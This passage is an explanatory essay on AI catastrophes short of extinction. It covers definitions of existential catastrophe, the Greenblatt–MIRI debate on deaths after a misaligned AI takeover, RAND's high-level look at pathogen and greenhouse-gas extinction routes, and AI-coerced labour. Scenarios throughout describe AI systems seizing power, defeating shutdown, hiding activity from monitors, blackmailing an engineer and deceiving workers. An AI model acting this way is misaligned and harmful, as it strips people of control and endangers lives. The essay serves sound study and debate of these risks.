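# Catastrophes from Advanced AI That Fall Short of Human Extinction

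## What counts as a catastrophe short of extinction?

A catastrophe short of extinction does enormous harm across the world but leaves people alive. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry that AI systems could seize power and keep it, that a small group could use AI to rule everyone else, or that AI could help bring down the economies and governments people depend on. Outcomes with survivors are harder to classify than human extinction, which is simply the death of every human being. Philosophers who classify them focus less on the number of deaths than on whether the survivors could ever recover.

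### Three futures with people in them

Three invented futures, none of them a forecast, give the argument something to work on.

In the *managed world*, AI systems run the power grids, factories, banks and armed forces. Over a few years, they took control without authorization while pursuing aims their developers never intended, and every attempt to shut them down failed. Several billion people are alive and have food, housing and medicine. Parliaments still meet, but no vote, lawsuit or strike changes anything the systems do.

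In the *ruled world*, humans are still in charge, but only a few dozen of them. A group that controlled the best AI systems used them to watch everyone else and to replace the soldiers and police who might have refused to fire. The group's heirs now control the same systems, and nobody outside the group can remove them.

In the *broken world*, nobody rules. A series of AI-assisted attacks and automated failures stopped payments, then fuel deliveries, then electricity, and governments that could no longer pay police or supply hospitals collapsed. Hundreds of millions of people died. The survivors farm, barter and pay local armed men for protection. They still have books and tools, and some of them remember how to run a power station.

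The managed world is a case of AI takeover, in which AI systems that no human group controls gain effectively all power. These systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims contrary to what their developers intended. The people have suffered disempowerment, which is the loss of their ability to influence the decisions that shape their future. Disempowerment can happen with or without force. Enslavement is narrower and means control over a person that amounts to ownership. The managed world as described does not involve enslavement, but it would if the systems assigned people to mines and hunted down those who left.

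People in the ruled world are just as disempowered, but other people disempowered them, so this is not an AI takeover, however much AI the rulers use. In the broken world, order has broken down, meaning that states and other institutions fail to keep people safe, enforce rules and supply necessities. Lock-in means that a state of affairs has become extremely hard to reverse. The ruled world is locked in because the story was written that way, but it is much less obvious whether the broken world is locked in too.

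### Bostrom's definition and Ord's three kinds

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The event itself, if it happens, is an existential catastrophe.

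Bostrom defines existential risk by classifying harms according to their scope and severity. Scope ranges from a single person to almost all future generations. Severity ranges from barely noticeable, through endurable, to what he calls crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A risk is existential if the harm would be crushing and affect nearly every generation to come. A disaster that killed a billion people but left later generations able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one, because the harm would be very severe and worldwide but humanity could still recover.

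Bostrom's scheme therefore included catastrophes with survivors from the start. Besides extinction, he lists "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches the highest level of technology open to it, and "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches that level in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. A fourth class covers ruin that comes after that. One form of stagnation is a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Bostrom writes that one might expect people to rebuild even after a worldwide nuclear war, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse must explain why they would not. The description of the broken world does not include such an explanation.

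The philosopher Toby Ord uses a shorter list in *The precipice* (2020). He sorts existential catastrophes by their lasting outcome: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world with its civilisation intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). He then divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want that outcome.

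- In an *enforced* dystopia some people want it and impose it on the rest. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the familiar picture, and the ruled world belongs here.
- In an *undesired* dystopia nobody wants it. The writer Scott Alexander has a toy example: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Each citizen hates the system and each complies, because no one can safely stop first.
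- In a *desired* dystopia most or all of the people approve. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a guide to these terms, quotes Ord's examples, which include a world that fixes a single fundamentalist religion in place for good and one that never recognises some major form of injustice.

The managed world fits this list badly. Its people did not want it, but they are fed and healthy, and a reader could reasonably doubt that their lives have "little or no value". Whether it belongs on the list depends on how much of a future's value comes from people controlling it themselves, which a definition alone cannot settle.

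Both philosophers also use "humanity" to mean something broader than the biological species. Bostrom means intelligent life that began on Earth, so he need not count the gradual replacement of *Homo sapiens* by worthy descendants as a catastrophe. The species could therefore die out without an existential catastrophe, although nearly all the argument about AI concerns the reverse case, an existential catastrophe in which people survive but their prospects are lost.

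### Lost potential or lost expected value

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions both depend on the word "potential", whose meaning is unclear. Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has examined what the word might mean, and one of her cases is directly relevant to the ruled world.

In the most literal sense, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it. Another approach replaces potential with expected value, which is the sum of every possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a totalitarian government that takes over the whole world. Its technology makes it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. Because they could still succeed and go on to flourish, humanity's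 potential in the literal sense has hardly fallen, and the takeover is an existential catastrophe only if we measure the loss in expected value, which has fallen sharply.

Invented numbers can illustrate the gap. Suppose immediate, painless extinction is worth 0, the best possible future is worth 100, and humanity's prospects before the takeover had an expected value of 60. Suppose also that a future under the dictatorship is worth 2, and that a revolt has a 1% chance of succeeding and restoring the earlier prospects. The takeover then lowers the expected value from 60 to 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 60 = 2.58, while the best possible future is still worth 100.

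Greaves turns the idea into a test. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

EV(before) − EV(given C) > α × [EV(before) − EV(given X)]

where EV is the expected value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is whatever counts as a large fraction. She suggests 90%, and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. With the numbers above, the left side is 57.42 and the right side, at 90%, is 54. The dictatorship passes the test in spite of its escape hatch.

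She also considers rescuing "potential" by measuring how well things would go if humanity followed the best course available to it. This fails too, because what makes a permanent dictatorship frightening is that nobody expects humanity to follow that course. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is expected value. Ord would probably accept her verdict on the dictatorship, since he explicitly includes cases where "there remains some remote chance of recovery". The two seem to share the same judgement and disagree about how to word it.

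Another of Greaves's cases matters for outcomes with survivors. A dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else rationally goes on hoping that the resistance will win. Greaves holds that the catastrophe happened on the day of the takeover, and that learning the truth later would be terrible news but not a second catastrophe. She measures what an event would bring about if it happened and leaves out what it would merely reveal, an operation called counterfactual imaging. It follows that people living through a permanent catastrophe may have no way to tell it from a temporary one.

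The other case is deliberately unrealistic. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all live in torment, and after the year 2200 everything returns to normal. The loss of value could equal that of extinction, even though it is temporary. Greaves leans towards excluding such cases, and her preferred definition is an event that brings about the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. This restriction keeps the focus on the cases that worry people in practice. It also means that a catastrophe can be as bad as extinction without being existential, and it is slightly awkward to apply to the dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. If the revolt succeeds, Greaves would describe an existential catastrophe followed by an equally huge stroke of good fortune, so "permanent" in her definition has to mean something like "permanent as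 far as the evidence went at the time".

### What it takes to show that harm is permanent

Even with a definition of catastrophe, we still need to know when there are good grounds to believe that an AI accident or misuse of AI would cause one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) addresses this question. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments or probability estimates, and is mainly useful for checking the rigor of other people's arguments.

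They name three endpoints:

1. **Human extinction**: no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive.
2. **Irreversible civilisational collapse**: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
3. **Permanent human disempowerment**: humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, along with every realistic means of getting it back.

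Extinction and collapse match Ord's list. Disempowerment does not quite match his dystopia, because Sienicki and Sienicki allow that humanity could be disempowered and still survive and prosper materially. The managed world clearly fits under disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that calling such a world an existential catastrophe requires a value judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

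They lay out a chain of steps from an accident to any of these endpoints. An AI-related hazard has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, recovery fails, and the outcome becomes permanent. They write that "Each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument", and evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. In the case of the broken world, a demonstration that AI agents can break into a power company's network would be relevant to the start of the chain. It would provide almost no evidence about whether engineers could restore supply within a month, and none about whether people generations later would have electricity.

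Disempowerment can also happen without a disaster. People hand important decisions to AI systems, perhaps for good reasons each time. They gradually lose the practical ability to contest those decisions, and eventually the means to reverse the arrangement. Delegation alone is weak evidence of disempowerment, since people constantly delegate authority and take it back when it suits them. A case for disempowerment needs reasons to think that people would at some point be unable to take back the authority they delegated.

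The two paths give a simple piece of probability accounting:

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome with no catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three endpoints after a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe is 10% and that Q is 95%. The first term is then 0.5%, a twentieth of the chance of the catastrophe. Whether the first term is large or small depends mostly on Q, which people who argue about AI disasters often leave unstated. The second term covers gradual disempowerment, and an estimate based only on disasters implicitly sets it to zero.

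Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will, and that a low estimated chance of recovery is not yet an irreversible loss. Greaves's preferred definition places the catastrophe at the moment of takeover, because the odds of recovery are already so low. Sienicki and Sienicki instead define an endpoint by what actually happens to humanity, and treat the odds as a description of what we don't know. If a revolt with a 1% chance of success did succeed, Greaves would call the takeover an existential catastrophe that was reversed by luck, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki would presumably conclude that humanity never reached the endpoint. The difference hardly matters for deciding what to prevent, but it matters a good deal for judging, while events are still unfolding, whether all is lost.

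### Who holds power, and can people recover?

Most of the outcomes fit in a small table with two questions. Who holds power afterwards? And is there a realistic way back?

| Who holds power afterwards | Recovery is possible | No realistic recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | An AI takeover that people later reverse | A permanent AI takeover: **the managed world** |
| A few people | A dictatorship that eventually falls | An enforced dystopia that never ends: **the ruled world** |
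| Nobody | A breakdown of order, then rebuilding: **the broken world** | Unrecoverable collapse |

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws a similar line for the top row. It reserves "strict" loss of control for harm that nobody could ever contain, with extinction as its chief example, and uses "bounded" for losses that people could ultimately reverse. The table differs by placing permanent outcomes with survivors in a column that excludes extinction.

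Small changes to the stories would move them between columns. The managed world is in the right-hand column because every attempt at shutdown failed and the story includes no other way out. If the systems still needed human technicians to keep their chip factories running, those technicians would have bargaining power, and the case for permanence would be weaker. The broken world is on the left because its people kept their knowledge and tools. It would move to the right if someone supplied Bostrom's missing account, perhaps a hazard that returns each time people rebuild. By Greaves's reckoning, the ruled world would stay on the right even with a 1% chance of revolt. Where to draw the line between the columns is a judgement about probability, and reasonable people will disagree about it.

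The rows are not cleanly separated either. A warlord with a stock of working AI weapons could reunite a ruined world under their rule, which would move it out of the bottom row. Sienicki and Sienicki note that permanent disempowerment can coincide with a collapse from which civilisation recovers, so recovery alone does not show who ended up in charge. Alexander's electric-shock society belongs in the bottom row because nobody there has power over the rules, yet its order is perfect. Undesired dystopias and ruined civilisations share that row but have very little in common beyond the lack of a ruler.

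The left-hand column includes severe outcomes too, such as the broken world, in which hundreds of millions of people died. Whether policy should give any outcome in the table as much weight as extinction remains an open moral question.

### Why "doom" runs them together

Public debate rarely distinguishes between these categories. It often centres on p(doom), a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or something similar. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an Axios news explainer from September, notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The article then lists estimates one after another: 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and 10–25%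 from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei's figure is for "a catastrophic outcome", which need not kill everyone, although the article's headline is about AI killing us all.

The word "existential" causes part of the confusion. To most people it suggests a threat to existence, and *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that it does not bring to mind the other half of Bostrom's definition, which covers outcomes that people survive. Convergence Analysis found even writers in the field using "existential risk" when they meant only extinction, and recommends that anyone who means extinction say "extinction".

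The causes of these catastrophes also overlap, which makes it easy to slide from one to another. An AI system that escapes human control appears in accounts of both extinction and the managed world, and a cyberattack on infrastructure can lead to a bad year in one account and permanent collapse in another. A speaker who describes only the cause can leave the audience to imagine the outcome.

Combining extinction and permanent disempowerment in one estimate can hide disagreement. Suppose one person puts extinction at 18% and disempowerment at 2%, while another puts extinction at 2% and disempowerment at 18%. Both will report a p(doom) of 20% and believe they agree, though the first thinks an AI catastrophe would probably leave no survivors and the second thinks it would probably leave billions. Expert surveys have the same problem when one question covers both outcomes.

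## Would AI systems that seized power kill everyone or leave people alive?

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) predict that an AI takeover would kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that some people would probably survive. The two sides share more premises than these conclusions suggest, and they mostly disagree about whether an AI that had seized power would care about people even slightly.

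In this debate, an AI system "cares" about people if it would give up some time or resources to keep them alive, regardless of what, if anything, it feels.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* describes an AI that has no concern for people and has some large aim that more energy and material would help it achieve. Forests, animals and human bodies all contain usable energy. The system could mine asteroids, but it would still have reason to collect anything that yields more energy than collecting it uses. Even if it left living things alone, it would seek the sun's energy, and the Earth would freeze if its machines captured most of the sunlight. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that if AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

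People might also resist. A civilisation that had just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at every kind of intellectual work) could build a second, which might rival the first. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than policing them forever. MIRI's *The Problem* argues more generally that an AI would be less likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if somebody switched it off or changed that goal, so people who might do either are obstacles. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Their estimate requires both that AI takes over and that the takeover kills everyone, so it implies that a takeover, if it happened, would have a more than 90% chance of killing everyone.

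In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online essay accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that an AI would keep people alive because they are useful. They imagine an AI that values symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical and make many wheels, but the AI could make more symmetrical things by rearranging the same atoms. Even if it had an odd notion of symmetry that only human bodies satisfied, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the clones using few resources than to let today's population live as it does now. Factory farms that cared mainly about egg production treated hens in much this way. The argument shows that usefulness would not protect people from a system able to build something better, but it has less force for the period before the system can do so.

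*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than scenarios with survivors and argues against letting such "niche scenarios" distract from it. It gives the analogy of a friend lifting a vial of poison to their lips. You shout that they will die, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save them and leave them paralysed. This is a fair reason not to drink, and Greenblatt himself says that moving between 25% and 90% expected deaths probably shouldn't change what anyone does. But it doesn't establish how unlikely survival is, and Soares has been less certain about that than the title of the book suggests. In the comments under his essay, he denied that he was arguing "with high confidence" against a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid converted into a computer. He also said he would not count it as survival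 if the AI built an optimised imitation of humanity, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as leaving people alive.

### What sparing people would cost

Greenblatt accepts that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he tries to work out how likely that is, and what else might happen, once misaligned AIs hold effectively all power. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, and he presents his percentages as guesses. A takeover could kill people in three ways:

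1. **The takeover itself.** Killing many people may help the AIs to win or to hold on to power, and failed attempts along the way could kill many more.
2. **Industrial expansion.** The AIs' factories and power plants multiply until they boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for materials.
3. **A wish to kill or remake people.** People feature heavily in training, so an AI could end up with strange aims that concern them in particular.

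Industry accounts for most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate, and it is also the danger an AI could most easily avert. Moving people to safety would probably delay the AIs by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. AIs that wanted to expand through space would reach fewer galaxies after a delay, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach, but Greenblatt thinks they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar estimate in reply to Soares. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year and argued that societies would willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature, or on honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

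So a very weak motive might be enough for an AI to spare people, and Greenblatt sees two possible sources. Training might leave the AI with a mild preference for people staying alive, or the AI might expect a reward for sparing them. That reward could come from aliens it someday meets. It could also come through acausal trade, a kind of bargain between parties who never communicate. Each party works out what the other would do and does its part because it expects the other, reasoning the same way, to do the same. An AI might spare people because it concludes that powerful beings far away, who would want people spared, will do something it values in return.

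AI systems that cared slightly about people might still not save them. An "impatient" AI might consider a month's delay a serious loss. Several AIs might be racing one another, so that any that stopped to build shelters would lose. Christiano considers this sort of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, since a few days' head start would not matter to the AIs as a group but could decide which of them wins. Or an AI might want to save people but never act on it, as large human organisations often fail to do small, cheap things unrelated to their main business.

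A commenter on Greenblatt's notes makes the more basic objection that caring slightly about something is different from setting aside a slight share of one's resources for it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if saving the Earth requires the AI to give up one galaxy, and there is anything it would rather do with that galaxy, the Earth is lost, however tiny a galaxy is as a fraction of the total. Greenblatt replies that he means the kind of care that leads an agent to make small sacrifices when they come up. He suggests that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy. Both kinds of mind seem possible, and nobody has shown which kind training would produce.

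Yudkowsky and Soares also worry, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that an AI with a faint preference for preserving people would have many other preferences that would distort that one. Plenty of people who love nature would gladly remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that was fond of humanity might similarly want to change it.

### From guesses to percentages

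For the industrial route, Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs care at least slightly at 85%, and the chance that slight care fails at 20%:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people, which lowers the failure rate from 20% to about 15%. Some AIs might not want rapid expansion. After these adjustments, he estimates a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

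The wish to kill or remake people adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. He guesses that if industry has not already killed everyone, fighting during the takeover, along with its aftermath, would kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Altogether he puts extinction at about 25%, given a takeover. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die on average:

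0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He therefore estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation. This is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that half the world would die. He counts remaking someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent as death, so some of the people he counts as dead would still be physically alive. By "extinction" he means that the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. The 75% is the chance that somebody is still alive, and the chance of people getting power back could be far smaller.

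The result depends heavily on the first number. One reader of the notes could not honestly go above 10–15% for slight care, on the grounds that an alignment effort good enough to make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. Soares likewise thinks that getting an AI to care a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Greenblatt answers that humans give some weight to the wishes of other intelligent creatures although nobody designed them to, and critics respond that he is generalising from a single example. With 10% in place of 85%, the multiplication gives

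0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

so the chance that slight care exists and is enough falls from about 70% to 8%.

A rough calculation, which is not Greenblatt's own, shows how far the final estimates would move. Let *c* be the chance that the AIs care at least slightly, and suppose that industry kills everyone whenever they don't. With *c* at 85% this gives a 15% chance of extinction through industry, the same as his figure. Keep his 4% and 5% for the other two causes and treat the three as independent:

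P(extinction) = 1 − *c* × 0.96 × 0.95

Then assume, as he does, that 35% of people die on average if extinction does not happen.

| Chance that the AIs care slightly | Chance that they care and it is enough | Extinction, given takeover | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68% | 22% | 50% |
| 35% | 28% | 68% | 79% |
| 10% | 8% | 91% | 94% |

The top row is close to Greenblatt's totals and the bottom row to MIRI's. A single guess about the motives of AI systems that don't exist yet can account for almost all of the difference between them.

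The middle row uses a number from Greenblatt's later comments. He put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at about 35%. He thought it about 75% likely that trade would give them enough incentive, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody else offers more for a different outcome. He says that most of his optimism comes from trade. This is the strangest step in the argument and the one others are most likely to reject. Soares says that one version of the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely. Another commenter points out that distant beings might trade for something other than our survival as we would want it, such as a pristine copy of humanity in storage. Someone who gives trade no weight but otherwise agrees with Greenblatt would put the chance of extinction at about two in three.

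After these exchanges, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If the extinction estimate also covers only industrial expansion, his total for extinction would rise to a little over 30%.

### Few deaths or nearly total deaths?

Greenblatt bases his guess for the takeover itself partly on human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. Plotters often do best by keeping things quiet. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, he thinks the AIs gained almost nothing by killing people at the end, and that killing them earlier would have invited a stronger response. One objection is that people who stage coups want a population to rule and need to trade with other countries, while an AI may want neither. Greenblatt points to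 countries that live off their minerals, whose rulers need very few of their citizens, but those rulers still need buyers for the minerals. Coups are decent evidence that seizing power need not be bloody, but they are poor evidence about what would happen to people afterwards.

One critic of the estimate expects either few people or nearly everyone to die. The critic argues that people would fight back rather than let the oceans boil, and would either beat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or be exterminated as a threat. Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals, for example, hold down a pandemic's death toll until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths jump. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. On this view, it would be an odd coincidence for an AI to be just capable and hostile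 enough to kill half of humanity.

The critic estimates a 63% chance that superintelligence kills under 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant surviving in zoo-like conditions. These figures cover all outcomes with superintelligence, including those in which it stays under control, so they aren't comparable to Greenblatt's 25%, which assumes a takeover. For takeovers alone, the critic puts expected deaths at around 89% of people, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

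The critic does not show the working for the 89%, but one simple reading reproduces it. Count only the 29% and the 8% as takeovers, and suppose that half of humanity dies in the middle group:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.89

If that is the method, it counts every future with few deaths as "no takeover" and gives no probability to the managed world, where AI systems take over and nearly everyone lives. The split between few deaths and extinction then becomes a split between no takeover and extinction, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. The point about resistance is still a good argument against Greenblatt's middling outcomes, in which billions die and the rest survive. It applies less to a takeover that leaves people too weak to resist and too harmless to be worth killing.

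### Could an AI kill everyone if it tried?

Whether anyone would survive depends on an AI's capabilities as well as its motives. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025), an opinion article in Scientific American, describes a study of those capabilities at RAND, an American research organisation. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician then tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. They counted a scenario as extinction only if it left no one alive.

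The team thought humanity would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter of a nuclear war, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. The fires would send less ash into the atmosphere than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed close to 100%, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The difficulty would be reaching communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening.

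Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move to the poles if necessary. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The AI would have to organise their production without international monitors noticing.

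Two of the three routes were therefore at least plausible, which weakened the hypothesis. Vermeer stresses how hard each route would be and says none could happen by accident. An AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after the society that supported it had collapsed.

These findings are compatible with the claim that people would die as a by-product, because the two arguments concern different stages. RAND examined an AI that starts out in a world people still run, where it must recruit helpers and avoid inspectors. Greenblatt, Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing an AI that has already won and no longer needs anyone's help. An industry big enough to boil the oceans would kill everyone even if extinction were not the AI's objective. The RAND findings are most useful for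 judging the takeover itself. They suggest that a struggle for power could kill an enormous number of people and still leave survivors, particularly if the main weapons were nuclear. The study did not examine what sort of society those survivors could build.

### How the survivors might live

People who survived could lead very different lives, which can reasonably be ranked by how much the AIs would sacrifice to allow them. The greatest sacrifice would be to leave the Earth habitable and do most of their building elsewhere. Greenblatt guesses that this would delay the AIs by less than three years and probably by less than one, which he still considers a tiny sacrifice for a patient system. People could then keep living in their own towns, much as they do in the managed world. This would require an AI that was strong enough to win without mass killing and had a motive to spare the planet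 as well as its people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a fairly hopeful version, in which people survive and flourish as far as their small share of resources allows. Training on human writing might make AIs about as reluctant to let humanity die out as people would be to let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out.

Putting people in shelters would slow the AIs' expansion less than preserving the biosphere would. The AIs could expand at full speed until they had the capacity to build shelters, pause to collect everyone, and then resume wrecking the biosphere. Greenblatt thinks the pause would probably last less than a month. The people inside would be alive and perhaps comfortable, but they would depend on the AIs for air and water and would have nowhere else to go. An AI might also confine people to use their labour.

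The option that requires the fewest resources is uploading, which means scanning people's brains and running them as software. It might take a trillionth of the AIs' resources or less. Greenblatt counts an upload as a survivor only if the person agreed to be uploaded or would accept it on reflection, and counts copies that are stored but never run as dead. Many people, religious or not, would probably say that all the uploads are dead.

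How good survivors' lives would be depends on more than the resources needed to keep them alive, since an AI could care about people in peculiar ways. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples, which they do not offer as predictions. An AI might keep people apart so that they could not kill one another. It might hold them to the moral values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or grant their spiteful wishes along with their kind ones. Or it might put everyone's digitised brain into a simulated world and leave them alone there, where the first person to master the simulation could rule the rest until the stars burn out.

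## Could AI systems force people to work for them?

An AI system that had seized power but still needed people to maintain its machines would have a reason to keep those people alive, and possibly to make them work. Stories about AI often call this enslavement. That word has a fairly precise legal meaning, which many of the futures people use it for would not meet.

### What counts as slavery or forced labour

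Under the 1926 Slavery Convention, people are in slavery when someone exercises over them "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Few people today have a legal owner, but international courts now agree that someone can be a slave without one, as the law professor Jean Allain explains in *Slavery Convention*. In 2016 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in a case about workers on a Brazilian estate, held that the powers of ownership amount to control over a person who has lost much of their liberty. The controller must also intend to exploit that person, for example by using them, profiting from them or transferring them to someone else. Allain summarizes this as "control tantamount to possession".

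The International Labour Organisation (ILO) treaty *International Labor Convention (No. 29) Concerning Forced or Compulsory Labour* (1930) defines forced labour as any work exacted "under the menace of any penalty" from a person who has not offered it voluntarily. The penalty need not be violent. *Forced labour and related concepts*, an ILO guide for governments, includes threats to withhold wages, report someone to the immigration authorities, or deprive them of food and shelter. Consent must also last throughout the job, so someone who took it willingly may still be in forced labour if threats now stop them from leaving.

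A further treaty in 1956 covered conditions close to slavery, including serfdom. A serf has to live and work on another person's land, owes that person some fixed service, and is not free to change this status. If AI systems let families live in the last habitable valley on condition that they and their children maintained its dam, the families would be better described as serfs than as slaves.

Convention 29 has exceptions for military service, ordinary civic duties, convict labour under public supervision, small communal tasks and emergencies. The emergency exception matters most here because it covers any circumstance that endangers the existence or well-being of the population. An AI system that ran the electricity grid could classify every repair as an emergency, and would often be right. According to the ILO guide, each exception has limits, and work outside them can still count as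 forced labour imposed by the state.

The definitions describe the victim's situation and do not restrict who the master can be, so AI systems could probably fill that role in practice. A court might struggle to apply the requirement that the master intend to exploit someone to an AI system. The treaties also rely on states to punish offenders, which would achieve little if the offender had taken over the state.

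Here is how some possible scenarios compare, on a plain reading of the definitions:

| Scenario | Forced labour? | Slavery? | Is humanity disempowered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems rule, feed everyone and require no work (the managed world) | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems rule and pay technicians, who can quit without penalty | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems rule and cut off food to any town that refuses to send technicians | Yes | Depends how closely they control each person | Yes |
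| AI systems rule, lock technicians in a chip factory and move them between sites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems rule and keep everyone in sealed shelters, but require no work | No | Probably not, because they exploit nobody | Yes |
| One AI agent blackmails an engineer into working for it, in a world people still run | Yes | Probably not | No |

The people in the sealed shelters do no work, but they have lost far more than the blackmailed engineer. An outcome can therefore be terrible and permanent without slavery or forced labour.

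Work obtained by deception is harder to classify. The ILO lists false promises about the work or the employer among the things that can undermine consent. A technician who repairs servers for a company without knowing that it is a front for an AI system hasn't given informed consent to the job. But unless the technician is also threatened with a penalty, this is fraud rather than forced labour.

### When force pays better than wages

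Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to build something better than people would have no use for them. Until then, it might need people badly. Computers need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and the machines that supply these need minerals and repairs. A system that controlled every network but had few capable robots could plan this work without being able to do it.

That would give technicians a strong bargaining position, because an AI might not survive a month without power, while a factory owner can get through a month's strike. The AI could pay the technicians what they asked or try to take away their ability to refuse to work.

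For most of human history, most labour transactions depended on the threat of force, according to *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011), so we can't assume that paying workers is normally the better choice. The paper also cites a 2009 ILO estimate that more than 12 million people were still in forced labour. Private employers in trades such as farming, mining and domestic service held about two-thirds of them.

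The economist Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), first presented in 1969 as *The Causes of Slavery*, offers an explanation of when employers turn to force. Suppose that good land is plentiful and anyone can start a farm. A landowner who wants to hire a worker has to offer at least what that worker could earn farming alone, which leaves the landowner with almost nothing. Owning workers is then worth much more than owning land. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two of them can. His main case was Russia, where peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory while the government wanted to support a large class of military servants. The peasants were free before 1550 and were serfs a hundred years later.

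An AI with abundant computers and scarce technicians would be in much the same position as those Russian landowners. Domar also gives a rule for when an owner would free a slave in order to hire a free worker:

extra output of a free worker > wage of a free worker − subsistence cost of a slave

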